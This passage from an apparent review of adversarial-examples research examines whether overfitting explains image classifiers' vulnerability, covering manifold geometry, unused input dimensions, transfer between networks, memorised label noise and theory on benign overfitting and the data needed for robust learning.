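The estimated manifolds are also crude. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder covered only airplanes and cars, and its reconstructions were an average distance of 7.88 from the originals. Shamir and colleagues also report a mean squared error that implies a smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that exceeds the typical adversarial change of 0.30. The directions they call on-manifold therefore belong to a surface that is further from the image than the decision boundary is.

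Under this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The distance to the boundary grows off the manifold but stays about the same along it, so more of the shortest path across the boundary lies along the manifold. This would explain why attacks on robust networks produce changes that resemble the target class. The model also implies that robust and standard networks have broadly similar boundaries, whereas Ilyas and colleagues hold that robust networks rely on different patterns in the image. Shamir and colleagues show the deepening only in a three-dimensional example and leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

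Two 2026 preprints bear on the pictures of the boundary as a tilted plane or a dimpled sheet, although neither was designed to test them. Salvatore and colleagues estimate a low dimension for natural images, which supports the premise of a thin manifold. But Paiton and colleagues crossed the boundary in 50 perpendicular directions, which implies that a boundary that stays close to the manifold must also bend around it in many off-manifold directions. Neither picture describes this bending.

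### Directions that training leaves alone

Overfitting cannot tilt a boundary along a direction in which the training images do not vary at all, because tilting it that way cannot help fit any label. The boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's SVMs never tilted along such directions, but those of neural networks can, because the networks start from random weights.

If x<sub>2</sub> is exactly zero in every training image, changing k has no effect on the training loss, so the gradient for k is zero and k keeps its initial value however long training lasts. A network that starts with k = 10 therefore still has that value after training, without having overfitted. If x<sub>2</sub> varies slightly, k gets a weak gradient. With a squared loss and a spread of 0.01, k settles 10,000 times more slowly than the weight on x<sub>1</sub>.

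Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer, of which only the first layer's weights are trained. The data lie in a linear subspace that leaves out ℓ of the d input dimensions. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length of at least

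√( kℓ / (2md) ),

where m is now the number of hidden units and k the number that are active for the given input. The number of training images and the arrangement of the classes within the subspace do not matter.

Real images come close to satisfying the assumption about the data. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 dimensions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay within those dimensions and half of the units were active, the gradient perpendicular to them would have a length of at least 0.48. If the scores were linear, a gradient of length 0.48 would put the boundary about two units from an image with a score of 1.

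They also proved that a perpendicular change can flip the label, and that the same direction works for every input with that label. The theorem requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units, so with the 2,856 unused dimensions in the CIFAR-10 example, it covers networks of at most eight hidden units. Its bound on the length of the change is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and push the output toward the other class, the bound is about 47 times the score, while the images have a length of about 55 under the scaling that Melamed and colleagues consider. The theorem shows that the mechanism exists but gives little indication of how large the effect is in a real network.

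The mechanism suggests two remedies. Starting from smaller random weights leaves smaller weights in the unused directions, and an L2 penalty shrinks those weights at every step, since the data provide no gradient to restore them. Melamed and colleagues show that both can make the network more robust to input changes in those directions, and their experiments suggest that the effect may extend to deeper networks. L2 regularisation can therefore reduce a boundary's tilt even without overfitting, so its success in LeNet does not prove that overfitting caused the tilt.

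Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, had already identified the number of unused dimensions, which they call the codimension, as a main source of adversarial examples. A robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube around the manifold, and the tube extends in every dimension even if the manifold has only two. They showed that when training points lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet, just densely enough for the balls around them to cover the sheet, the balls cover at most π/d of the tube, where d is the total number of dimensions. That is 31% in 10 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. In high dimensions, training that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls therefore leaves nearly all of the tube unconstrained, although a network may generalise beyond them.

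To vary the codimension alone, they placed two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks to tell them apart. The best possible boundary stays at a distance of 1 from both circles however many dimensions are added, but the trained networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. The added coordinates were zero for every training point, so a likely cause is that the weights on those coordinates kept their initial values, as in Melamed and colleagues' theorem.

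Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that 88% to 97% of the adversarial changes were within 10° of perpendicular to the circles. This is less informative than it sounds, because the direction straight towards the other circle is itself perpendicular, and in 501 dimensions nearly every random direction is also within 10° of perpendicular.

Adversarial training did not fully solve the problem. On two parallel sheets 2 apart, networks trained against changes of length 1 still had adversarial examples closer than that, and had more of them as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped. A nearest-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust with the original 450, because moving away from both sheets in an unused direction increases the distance to every training point without changing which one is closest. Since the same data permit a robust rule, the vulnerability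 comes from how networks fill in the unused space. On photographs, though, nearest-neighbour classifiers perform poorly even when the images are unaltered.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, the data lie on concentric spheres, so only one direction at each point leads off the manifold, and Gilmer and his co-authors found errors on the spheres themselves. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) still described the evidence as insufficient to show that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

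Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined both kinds of adversarial example in the same networks. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula, so that they could compute the nearest point on the true manifold. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto it, they almost always recovered the original image, which means the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same for handwritten characters, using an approximate manifold. But as with the dimpled manifold, most directions would be nearly perpendicular to a surface with so few dimensions by chance alone.

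To find on-manifold examples, they attacked the code from which a generative network produces the image instead of the pixels:

maximise over ζ: loss( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3,

where f is the classifier, z the code of the image and dec the network that turns codes into images. They trained a separate generative network for each class, so that the altered image would still belong to its original class. Such examples existed in every dataset but were much harder to find. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and usually larger in pixel terms than those of an ordinary attack.

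Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 while keeping the network design fixed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because networks with lower test error have fewer of them and training on them lowers the test error further. Robustness to ordinary attacks, by contrast, did not depend on how well the network generalised.

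This is evidence against the hypothesis, which Tanay and Griffin carried over from SVMs to deep networks, that overfitting causes the tilt. If it did, additional training images should have reduced the tilt, because they reduce overfitting. The result fits better with the explanation that the tilt comes from leftover initial weights, because more images from the same manifold still provide no gradient in the unused directions. However, the result comes from small networks and mostly from simple greyscale images. Stutz and colleagues add that larger training sets do help when combined with adversarial training, which agrees with the RobustBench results.

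## Overfitting as a gap between training and test error

If overfitting means doing worse on new images than on training images, the results of Stutz and colleagues are evidence that it is not the cause of adversarial examples. But researchers also use the word in other ways.

Overfitting usually means a generalisation gap, where a network's error is higher on test images than on training images. It can also mean that what a network learns depends on chance, such as which images were in the training set or which random numbers set the initial weights. Some researchers use the word for a network that fits wrong labels, even if its test error stays low. Others use it in adversarial training, when a network resists attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones.

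If the generalisation gap causes adversarial examples, standard networks with hardly any gap should be hard to fool. If adversarial examples instead come from a network's dependence on accidents of its training images, standard networks trained on different images should have different adversarial examples, and a change to an image that fools one network should rarely fool another.

### Vulnerable networks with almost no gap

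In November 2014, the statistician Cosma Shalizi discussed the discovery of adversarial examples with a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, that the networks "aren't over-fitting in any obvious sense", because they did well on images held out from training. A participant added that a network could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without affecting its error rate, because the error rate is an average over the data.

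Shalizi suggested that the networks were doing what their designers had trained them to do. Even ten million training images leave large gaps around every image, and a network can perform well on images from the same source without sensibly classifying images that fall in those gaps.

The MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues can be used to compare the gap between training and test error directly with the distance to the decision boundary. The last column of the table gives the average change per pixel (root mean square) that made each model misclassify every training image.

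| Model | Training error | Test error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

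The linear classifier with weak weight decay has a gap of only 0.7 percentage points, yet it is about as easy to fool as the networks with hidden layers. Strong weight decay more than doubled the change needed to fool the linear classifier, but a smaller gap doesn't explain this because the gap was already so small. The autoencoder model has almost twice the gap of the weakly regularised linear classifier, but it takes a larger change to fool.

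The two networks with hidden layers label every training image correctly, yet an attacker can fool them on all of these images. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers on half of the training set and attacked them on test images. The average changes needed to fool them were between 0.058 and 0.062. If overfitting brought the boundary close to the images, training on fewer images and attacking new ones should both have reduced the change needed, but it stayed about the same.

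These are small networks without convolutions, but the same difficulty arises for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 misclassifies about 5% of test images, so the gap between its training and test error can be at most about 5 percentage points, yet attacks fool it on practically all of the other 95%. A small gap could still be a symptom of a function that varies too sharply everywhere. If so, networks with larger gaps should tend to have decision boundaries closer to the data.

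### Boundary distance as a predictor of generalisation

In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) looked for this tendency in a public benchmark of 550 convolutional networks trained on small images. The networks fall into eight groups, and those within a group differ in settings such as depth, width, dropout and weight decay. For each network, Mouton estimated the average distance from correctly classified training images to the boundary, then compared how the networks ranked by distance with how they ranked by test accuracy.

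The average rank correlation across the groups was 0.24, with a range from −0.14 to 0.68. Ignoring ties, an average of 0.24 means that the network with the more distant boundary was also the more accurate one in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Distance also predicted the generalisation gap poorly, scoring 4.38 on a scale from 0 to 100 designed to discount spurious correlations. Measurement error does not seem to be the reason, because a more exact search for the boundary hardly improved the predictions.

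Mouton obtained much better predictions by ignoring most directions. For a predicted class i and another class j, the usual estimate of the boundary distance is

(f<sub>i</sub>(x) − f<sub>j</sub>(x)) / ‖∇f<sub>i</sub>(x) − ∇f<sub>j</sub>(x)‖,

where f<sub>i</sub> and f<sub>j</sub> are the class scores. Mouton's version keeps only the part of the gradient difference that lies along the directions in which the training images vary most. Suppose the scores differ by 2 and the gradient difference has length 10, but only a component of length 1 lies along these directions. The ordinary distance is then 0.2 and the restricted distance is 2.

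Using three to eight such directions, depending on the dataset, and a more exact search raised the average rank correlation to 0.66, or about 83% of pairs ranked correctly. The score for predicting the gap rose to 28.1. In two groups where the restricted distance had predicted much better than the ordinary one, Mouton added more and more directions, and the predictions worsened until they were no better than those from the ordinary distance. The restricted changes were also plainly visible. Some blacked out parts of a CIFAR-10 image or altered its colours, and others added faint sleeves to a piece of clothing.

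How well a network generalises is therefore related to how far away the boundary is along directions in which real images differ. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is a poor guide to generalisation, because the shortest path across the boundary mostly follows other directions. In one of the eight groups, however, the distance restricted to directions in which real images differ predicted accuracy less well (a correlation of 0.22) than the unrestricted distance did (0.44).

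### Dropout, weight decay and more data

If a generalisation gap caused adversarial examples, the usual remedies for overfitting should make networks more robust. One remedy is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with dropout that had a test error of only 0.94% on MNIST, but the fast gradient sign method fooled this kind of network on most test digits. They also tested a model trained to reproduce the distribution of the digits, which one might expect to constrain it more than labels alone do. Its test error was 0.88% on unaltered digits and 97.5% under the same attack with a budget of 0.25.

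Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that weight decay is preferable to adversarial training, which tends to make a network more vulnerable to kinds of change it was not trained on. They report that weight decay works in a wider range of conditions and reduces all the kinds of generalisation error they consider, and that a small model trained with both methods resists several attacks. But an improvement from weight decay does not show that overfitting caused the vulnerability, because weight decay also makes a linear boundary less tilted and shrinks initial weights that the training images leave untouched. Both effects can occur without a gap between training and test error.

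Adding training images is the most direct way to reduce the gap between training and test error, but in experiments by Stutz and colleagues, it did not make standard networks more robust to ordinary attacks.

Training on adversarial examples can reduce ordinary overfitting, which is some evidence of a link in the opposite direction. Szegedy and colleagues used it to get the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and around 1.3% for carefully applied dropout. This worked only when they also generated adversarial changes to the outputs of hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their maxout network until it overfitted slightly, with a test error of 1.14%, and adversarial training reduced the error to an average of 0.78%.

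On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually makes networks less accurate on unaltered images, so its benefit on MNIST is not evidence that adversarial examples and the generalisation gap generally have the same cause.

### Changes that fool several networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples depend on chance details of training by checking whether they transfer, meaning that a change made to an image for one model also makes another model misclassify it. The table shows error rates for five of their MNIST models on altered training images. Each row gives the model for which they made the changes, with the average size of the change in brackets.

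| Changes made for | Linear, weak decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay (0.062) | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong decay (0.14) | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network (0.058) | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network (0.065) | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
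| Autoencoder model (0.086) | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| No changes | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

The bottom row shows that the strongly regularised linear classifier gets 21.2% of the images wrong without any attack, so error rates of 21% to 25% in its column do not show much transfer. In the columns for the two networks with hidden layers, the changes to the images cause every error, but most of the rates are below 10%. The largest changes, made for the strongly regularised linear classifier, transfer best.

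All of these models learned from the same 60,000 digits and could have picked up the same chance patterns. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the digits into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two networks of different sizes, A and B, on one half, and a third network, C, with the same design as A, on the other. They then computed adversarial changes to the test images for each network and also tested larger changes in the same directions.

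| Changes made for | Size of change | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

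From these results, they inferred that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to a particular model or training set. The best evidence is that the lengthened changes fooled networks trained on entirely different digits 22% to 50% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused almost no errors beyond the usual 2%.

The shorter changes transferred far less, but this can happen even when the networks' boundaries face similar directions. Suppose two networks have flat boundaries at the same distance r from an image, facing directions that differ by an angle θ. A change of length L straight towards one boundary moves the image by L cos θ towards the other. If L is only just r, the change crosses both boundaries only if they face exactly the same way. If L is 1.6 times r, roughly the amount by which the experiment lengthened the changes for A, it crosses both if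 θ is below about 51°. If the directions were unrelated, the change would act on the second network like random noise and would typically need to be about 28 times r to cross its boundary. Even partial transfer at 1.6 times r therefore means the boundaries face similar directions.

The training images still mattered. The lengthened changes fooled the other network 96% to 98% of the time when both networks had learned from the same half, but no more than 50% of the time when they had learned from different halves. Network size cannot explain this, because A and B shared a half but differ in size, while A and C are the same size. Three networks give only a rough estimate, but it suggests that these adversarial examples work partly because of the particular training sample, which is why the word "just" is needed in Szegedy and colleagues' inference.

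### Shared errors and shared overfitting

Goodfellow and colleagues made the argument from transfer more specific by comparing the wrong labels that different models give. If overfitted models behave arbitrarily away from their training images, there is no reason to expect them to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network on MNIST adversarial examples that had fooled a maxout network. When these models were also wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

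Because some digits resemble each other, even unrelated classifiers would choose the same wrong digit more often than the 11% expected from random guessing among nine. The difference between the softmax classifier and the RBF network is therefore more informative than a comparison with 11%, and it fits Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks learn something close to a common linear classifier. That explanation may not extend to larger images, however. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that it does not hold for ImageNet models, according to the review of earlier work in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025).

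Another experiment tested whether adversarial errors come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different initial weights, dropout choices and orders of training images, and averaged their outputs. The group misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples designed to fool the whole group and 87.9% of those designed to fool only one member, so the other eleven networks offered almost no protection.

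Random effects of a single training run therefore cannot explain most of these errors. But all twelve networks were trained on the same digits and could have overfitted to them in the same way. Only an experiment with separate training sets can rule this out. The budget of 0.25 is also about four times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed, and larger changes transfer more easily.

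Paiton and colleagues found similar boundary distances in MNIST networks with five random starts. This is weaker evidence than the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, because two networks can have equally close boundaries in different directions.

In the preprint *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many adversarial examples are specific to one network. They trained a convolutional ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, along with four copies that differed only in their random initialization. They attacked the first network and recorded how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of the four copies. They divided this by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A ratio near 1 means the copies' output changes about as much as if the image had really changed class. A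 ratio near 0 means their output hardly changes, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

At small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs. Above a certain budget, most successful examples also affected the other networks. For adversarially trained networks, this shift occurred at a larger budget, around 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

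The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made one set of examples with an ordinary attack and another with one designed to avoid transfer, both with a budget of 16/255. They then applied the slight crops, flips, rotations and colour changes they had used in training. The network still gave the ordinary examples the same wrong label 95.1% of the time. For the examples designed not to transfer, it gave the same wrong label only 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

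Dependence on accidents therefore explains some adversarial examples, especially those with the smallest changes. The share of bugs probably overstates how many, because a change that barely crosses one network's boundary may stop short of another's even if the two boundaries are nearly parallel, and because a confident network's output barely changes until the image is close to its boundary. The method also can't detect overfitting that all five networks share, since they learned from the same images.

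Adversarial examples transfer unevenly between convolutional networks of different designs. Klause and Bunzel compared many ImageNet networks and found that attacks made directly on each network had fairly consistent success rates, while the success rates of some transferred attacks varied greatly. They also scored how similarly each pair of networks represents images internally. The scores were moderate, from 0.32 to 0.57, where 1 means identical. For some types of attack, a model based on these scores could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

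When adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate random samples, accidents of either sample cannot be the whole explanation, but the transfer does not show what the networks have in common. They could have learned the same real patterns in the images, or the training method could push them towards similar boundaries whatever the sample. Both halves of MNIST also come from the same collection, so they share any peculiarities in how its digits were written and scanned. A network that relies on these peculiarities might fail on digits from elsewhere, but its MNIST test error would not show this.

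### Detecting overfitting to a test set

Researchers can also overfit to a test set by choosing, over many years, the network designs that score best on it. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, devised a way to check for this without collecting new images. They shift each correctly classified photograph by up to five pixels, looking for a position at which the network gets it wrong. Then they estimate the network's ordinary error rate from the shifted images as

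(1/m) Σ [1 if the network misclassifies x′, otherwise 0] / (1 + n(x′)),

where m is the number of images, x′ is an image after the attack, and n(x′) is the number of neighbouring positions that the attack would move onto x′.

The division corrects for the attack concentrating images at the network's errors. Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph at one position, and the attack moves the photograph there from three neighbouring positions. That error then occurs four times as often as it would without the attack, so each occurrence counts as a quarter of an error.

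If the network is independent of the test images, the weighted estimate should agree with the ordinary error rate apart from chance differences. If researchers have tuned the network to those images, the ordinary error rate will be too low, but the weighted estimate should be less affected because it also uses shifted images that played no part in the tuning. A disagreement between the two estimates is therefore the sign of overfitting. Adversarial shifts are not in themselves a sign of it, because they can exist whether or not the network was tuned to the test images.

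Werpachowski and colleagues first applied the test to the roughly 1.27 million ImageNet training images, where some overfitting was to be expected. They detected it with 99.9994% confidence for VGG16, a convolutional network. On the ImageNet test set they found no evidence of overfitting, with a p-value of 0.96 for VGG16 and 1 for ResNet-50, even after combining 120 training runs of ResNet-50. They caution that the test may be too weak, because it also failed to detect overfitting to the training images when they used a sample of those images about the size of the test set.

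## Overfitting to wrong labels, and overfitting during adversarial training

A network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and still have low test error. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), a preprint, calls this benign overfitting. But almost any large training set has some wrong labels, and the network must give the wrong answer at each mislabelled image and in some region around it. An attacker may be able to reach that region from a correctly classified image.

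### Wrong regions around wrong labels

The simplest classifier that memorises its training set is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. Suppose 5% of the training labels are wrong at random, and new points lie well inside their classes. The closest training point then has a wrong label 5% of the time, so the rule gets 5% of new points wrong, however large the training set is.

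But the nearest wrong region gets closer as the training set grows. Suppose a thousand points of one class lie at random along a line of length 1, and about 50 of them have wrong labels. A new point is then on average about 0.01 from the nearest wrongly labeled point. With 100,000 training points and the same share of wrong labels, the average distance falls to about 0.0001, while the test error stays the same.

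The distance to the nearest wrong label shrinks as n<sup>−1/d</sup> for n training points in d dimensions, so it shrinks much more slowly in more dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions. At d = 20, a hundred times as many training images would reduce the distance by only about a fifth.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, studied rules that fit every label but make fewer errors than the nearest-neighbour rule. One of these rules divides the space between training points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates between the labels at the corners. If one corner has a wrong label, the rule errs only where that corner has more than half the weight in the average. That region is a quarter of the triangle, but less than a millionth of the equivalent shape in 20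 dimensions. Yet it reaches halfway along every edge to a correctly labelled corner. A region can therefore be far too small for test images to be likely to fall in it and still extend a long way towards them.

Belkin and colleagues also proved a general result for classifiers that fit every training label and whose error approaches the best possible as the training set grows. If every point has some chance of getting a wrong label, the regions these classifiers get wrong shrink to almost nothing in total, but eventually there is one within any given distance of every point. The proof covers the data with small balls, each of which contains a mislabelled training point once the training set is large enough. They suggest this as a mechanism for adversarial examples in neural networks. It resembles the picture in "Intriguing properties of neural networks", where errors are rare but densely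 scattered, like the rational numbers.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, calculated how many training examples this takes. Suppose N balls of radius ρ cover the data, each ball contains a single class and an equal share of the data, and a share η of the labels is wrong. If the number of training examples is at least

(N/η) · ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits all the labels then has an error within 2ρ of every point. With 100 balls, 5% wrong labels and δ = 0.01, about 18,400 examples are enough. The theorem covers every kind of classifier, but it says little if covering the data takes an astronomical number of balls, as it may for photographs.

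### Experiments with injected wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether networks behave this way on a task built from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a fully connected network. With very little noise, the copies of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not separate the mislabelled copies from the rest. It did not fit the wrong labels, and its test error and error under attack both stayed low. With more noise, the network could separate the copies and memorised the wrong labels. At a noise variance of 1, test error stayed near zero over a range of flipping rates while error under attack rose steeply.

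The attack in this experiment could change each pixel by up to 64/255, which is easily visible. But a network with four convolutional layers, trained on all ten digits with some labels randomised, also became more vulnerable when tested with several limits on the pixel change. Its error under attack rose much faster than its test error.

In the two-image task, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last hidden layer. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones, there were far fewer adversarial examples than at the end. These observations connect the extra vulnerability to the memorised labels more directly than the error rates do.

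Adversarial training makes it harder to memorise a wrong label, since the network has to give that label to a whole neighbourhood of the image. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, a standard network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had randomised labels. Assuming they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 had wrong labels, and the adversarially trained network still fitted almost 90% of those.

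Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some unusual images with correct labels. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 with standard training correctly classified 99.98% of its training images and 95.25% of test images, while one trained against changes of l2 length 1 correctly classified 86.03% and 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues found that the robust networks misclassified some atypical training images and also test images that closely resembled them. Memorising such a training image helps a network classify the few new images that resemble it, so failing to memorise it lowers clean accuracy.

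### Fitting noise in linear models

For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, we can calculate exactly why memorised noise is harmless on new data but useful to an attacker. When there are more weights than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient descent finds the shortest one. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that as the number of examples grows, this solution's error on ordinary inputs can fall to zero while its error under attack grows without limit, even if the true relationship is robust.

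Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples. Each has a million faint, random inputs that form a vector of length 1, and each label has a random error of about 0.1. The model can fit each error by adding a small multiple of that example's vector to its weights. A new example's vector is almost perpendicular to all 1,000 training vectors, so the memorised errors shift its prediction by only about 0.003. But the weights that fit the errors form a vector of length 3.2, so an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along this vector shifts the prediction by 0.32, about 100 times as much.

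In general, the squared length of the weight vector is at least of order

nσ²/T,

where n is the number of examples, σ² the variance of the label errors and T the total variance of the faint inputs. Hao and Zhang show that penalising large weights does not always help. Under further assumptions about the data, any penalty strong enough to limit the error under attack makes the ordinary error many times larger than it would be without the penalty. They extend the main result to networks with one hidden layer, but only very wide ones whose weights barely change during training.

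If the labels contain no noise, the fitted weight vector cannot be longer than the true one, so the unlimited growth disappears. Fitting the data exactly can still do some harm, as Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved. They considered only attacks that leave the true answer unchanged. Let a² be the squared error of the fitted weights along the true weight vector, and b² the squared error perpendicular to it. The error under attacks of length ε is

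a² + (1 + ε²)b² + √( (8ε²/π) · b²(a² + b²) ).

Without an attack, the error is a² + b². An attacker can exploit only the perpendicular error, b, so reducing b² is worth some increase in a². If the true weight vector has length 1 and there are twice as many dimensions as examples, an exact fit gives a² = b² = 0.25. Shrinking all the fitted weights by a fifth raises a² to 0.36 and lowers b² to 0.16. The error without an attack rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the error under an attack with ε = 0.4 falls from 0.77 to 0.73.

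Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect in adversarially trained linear classifiers whose training labels were all correct, and in small networks trained to tell ones from threes on a cleaned version of MNIST. Stopping training early made them more robust. In the linear classifiers, the harm came from fitting the training data exactly, so flipping enough labels to make an exact fit impossible also lowered the error under attack, although regularisation worked better.

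Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit wrong labels and still be nearly as robust as possible against moderate perturbations. This is consistent with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, which applies only when the training data is dense enough for most new points to have a mislabelled example nearby.

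*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites analyses of benign overfitting in convolutional networks by Cao and colleagues (2022) and Kou and colleagues (2023). But *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* points out that almost all such theory for neural networks assumes far more dimensions than training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so the theory does not describe it directly.

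### How much do wrong labels explain?

Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified, and found wrong labels in the common benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10. Standard networks had memorised these labels, but several findings suggest that this accounts for only a small part of their vulnerability to adversarial examples.

Images in CIFAR-10 are too far apart for the simplest version of the mechanism, in which the attacker moves an image all the way to a mislabelled one. Going by the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" is several times the usual perturbation limit away from every training image labelled "dog". The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that memorising the mislabelled photograph makes nearby images of dogs vulnerable. Memorising it could still do so if the region wrongly classified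 as "cat" extends most of the way to them, and the images may be much closer together in a hidden layer than in pixel space.

The measured shape of the boundary also does not fit well with the idea that memorising wrong labels causes adversarial examples. Memorisation should leave small, separate pockets, but Fawzi and colleagues and Ford and colleagues found that the boundaries near photographs are close to flat in most directions. A classifier can also be vulnerable to adversarial examples without fitting every label, as the linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues were.

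Real labelling mistakes may also do less damage than random ones. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports experiments in which human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues themselves write that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make them robust. They name overly simple boundaries as a second cause. When they trained a ResNet-50 on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and merged its predictions into the broader categories, it was more robust than one trained directly on the broad categories. Li and colleagues later found much the same on CIFAR-10.

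### Why robust classification can need more data

A training set can be large enough for accurate classification but too small for robust classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of normally distributed points in d dimensions. The classes have means θ and −θ, each of length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to about d<sup>1/4</sup>.

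A single training example can be enough to classify new points from these clouds. Suppose each point has 3,072 values, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier can use one example from the first class as its weights. The noise in those weights mostly cancels when the classifier scores a new point. The scores average about 3,072 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 940, so the classifier gets fewer than one in a thousand new points wrong.

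Suppose an attacker moves every value by 0.5, half the distance from a class average to the midpoint between the classes. The noise in the weights no longer cancels, because the attacker can choose the sign of each change based on the sign of the corresponding weight. The weights have an average size of 3.3, so the attack lowers the score by about 5,050 and flips the predicted label of about 98% of points. If the weights are the average of ten examples, they contain less noise, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,010 and flips about 0.2% of points.

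For a general budget ε, Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification takes a number of examples of order

ε²√d,

up to a logarithmic factor. The square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, although the constants are unknown for anything like photographs. With fewer examples, no learning method can do much better than chance under attack, however much computation it uses.

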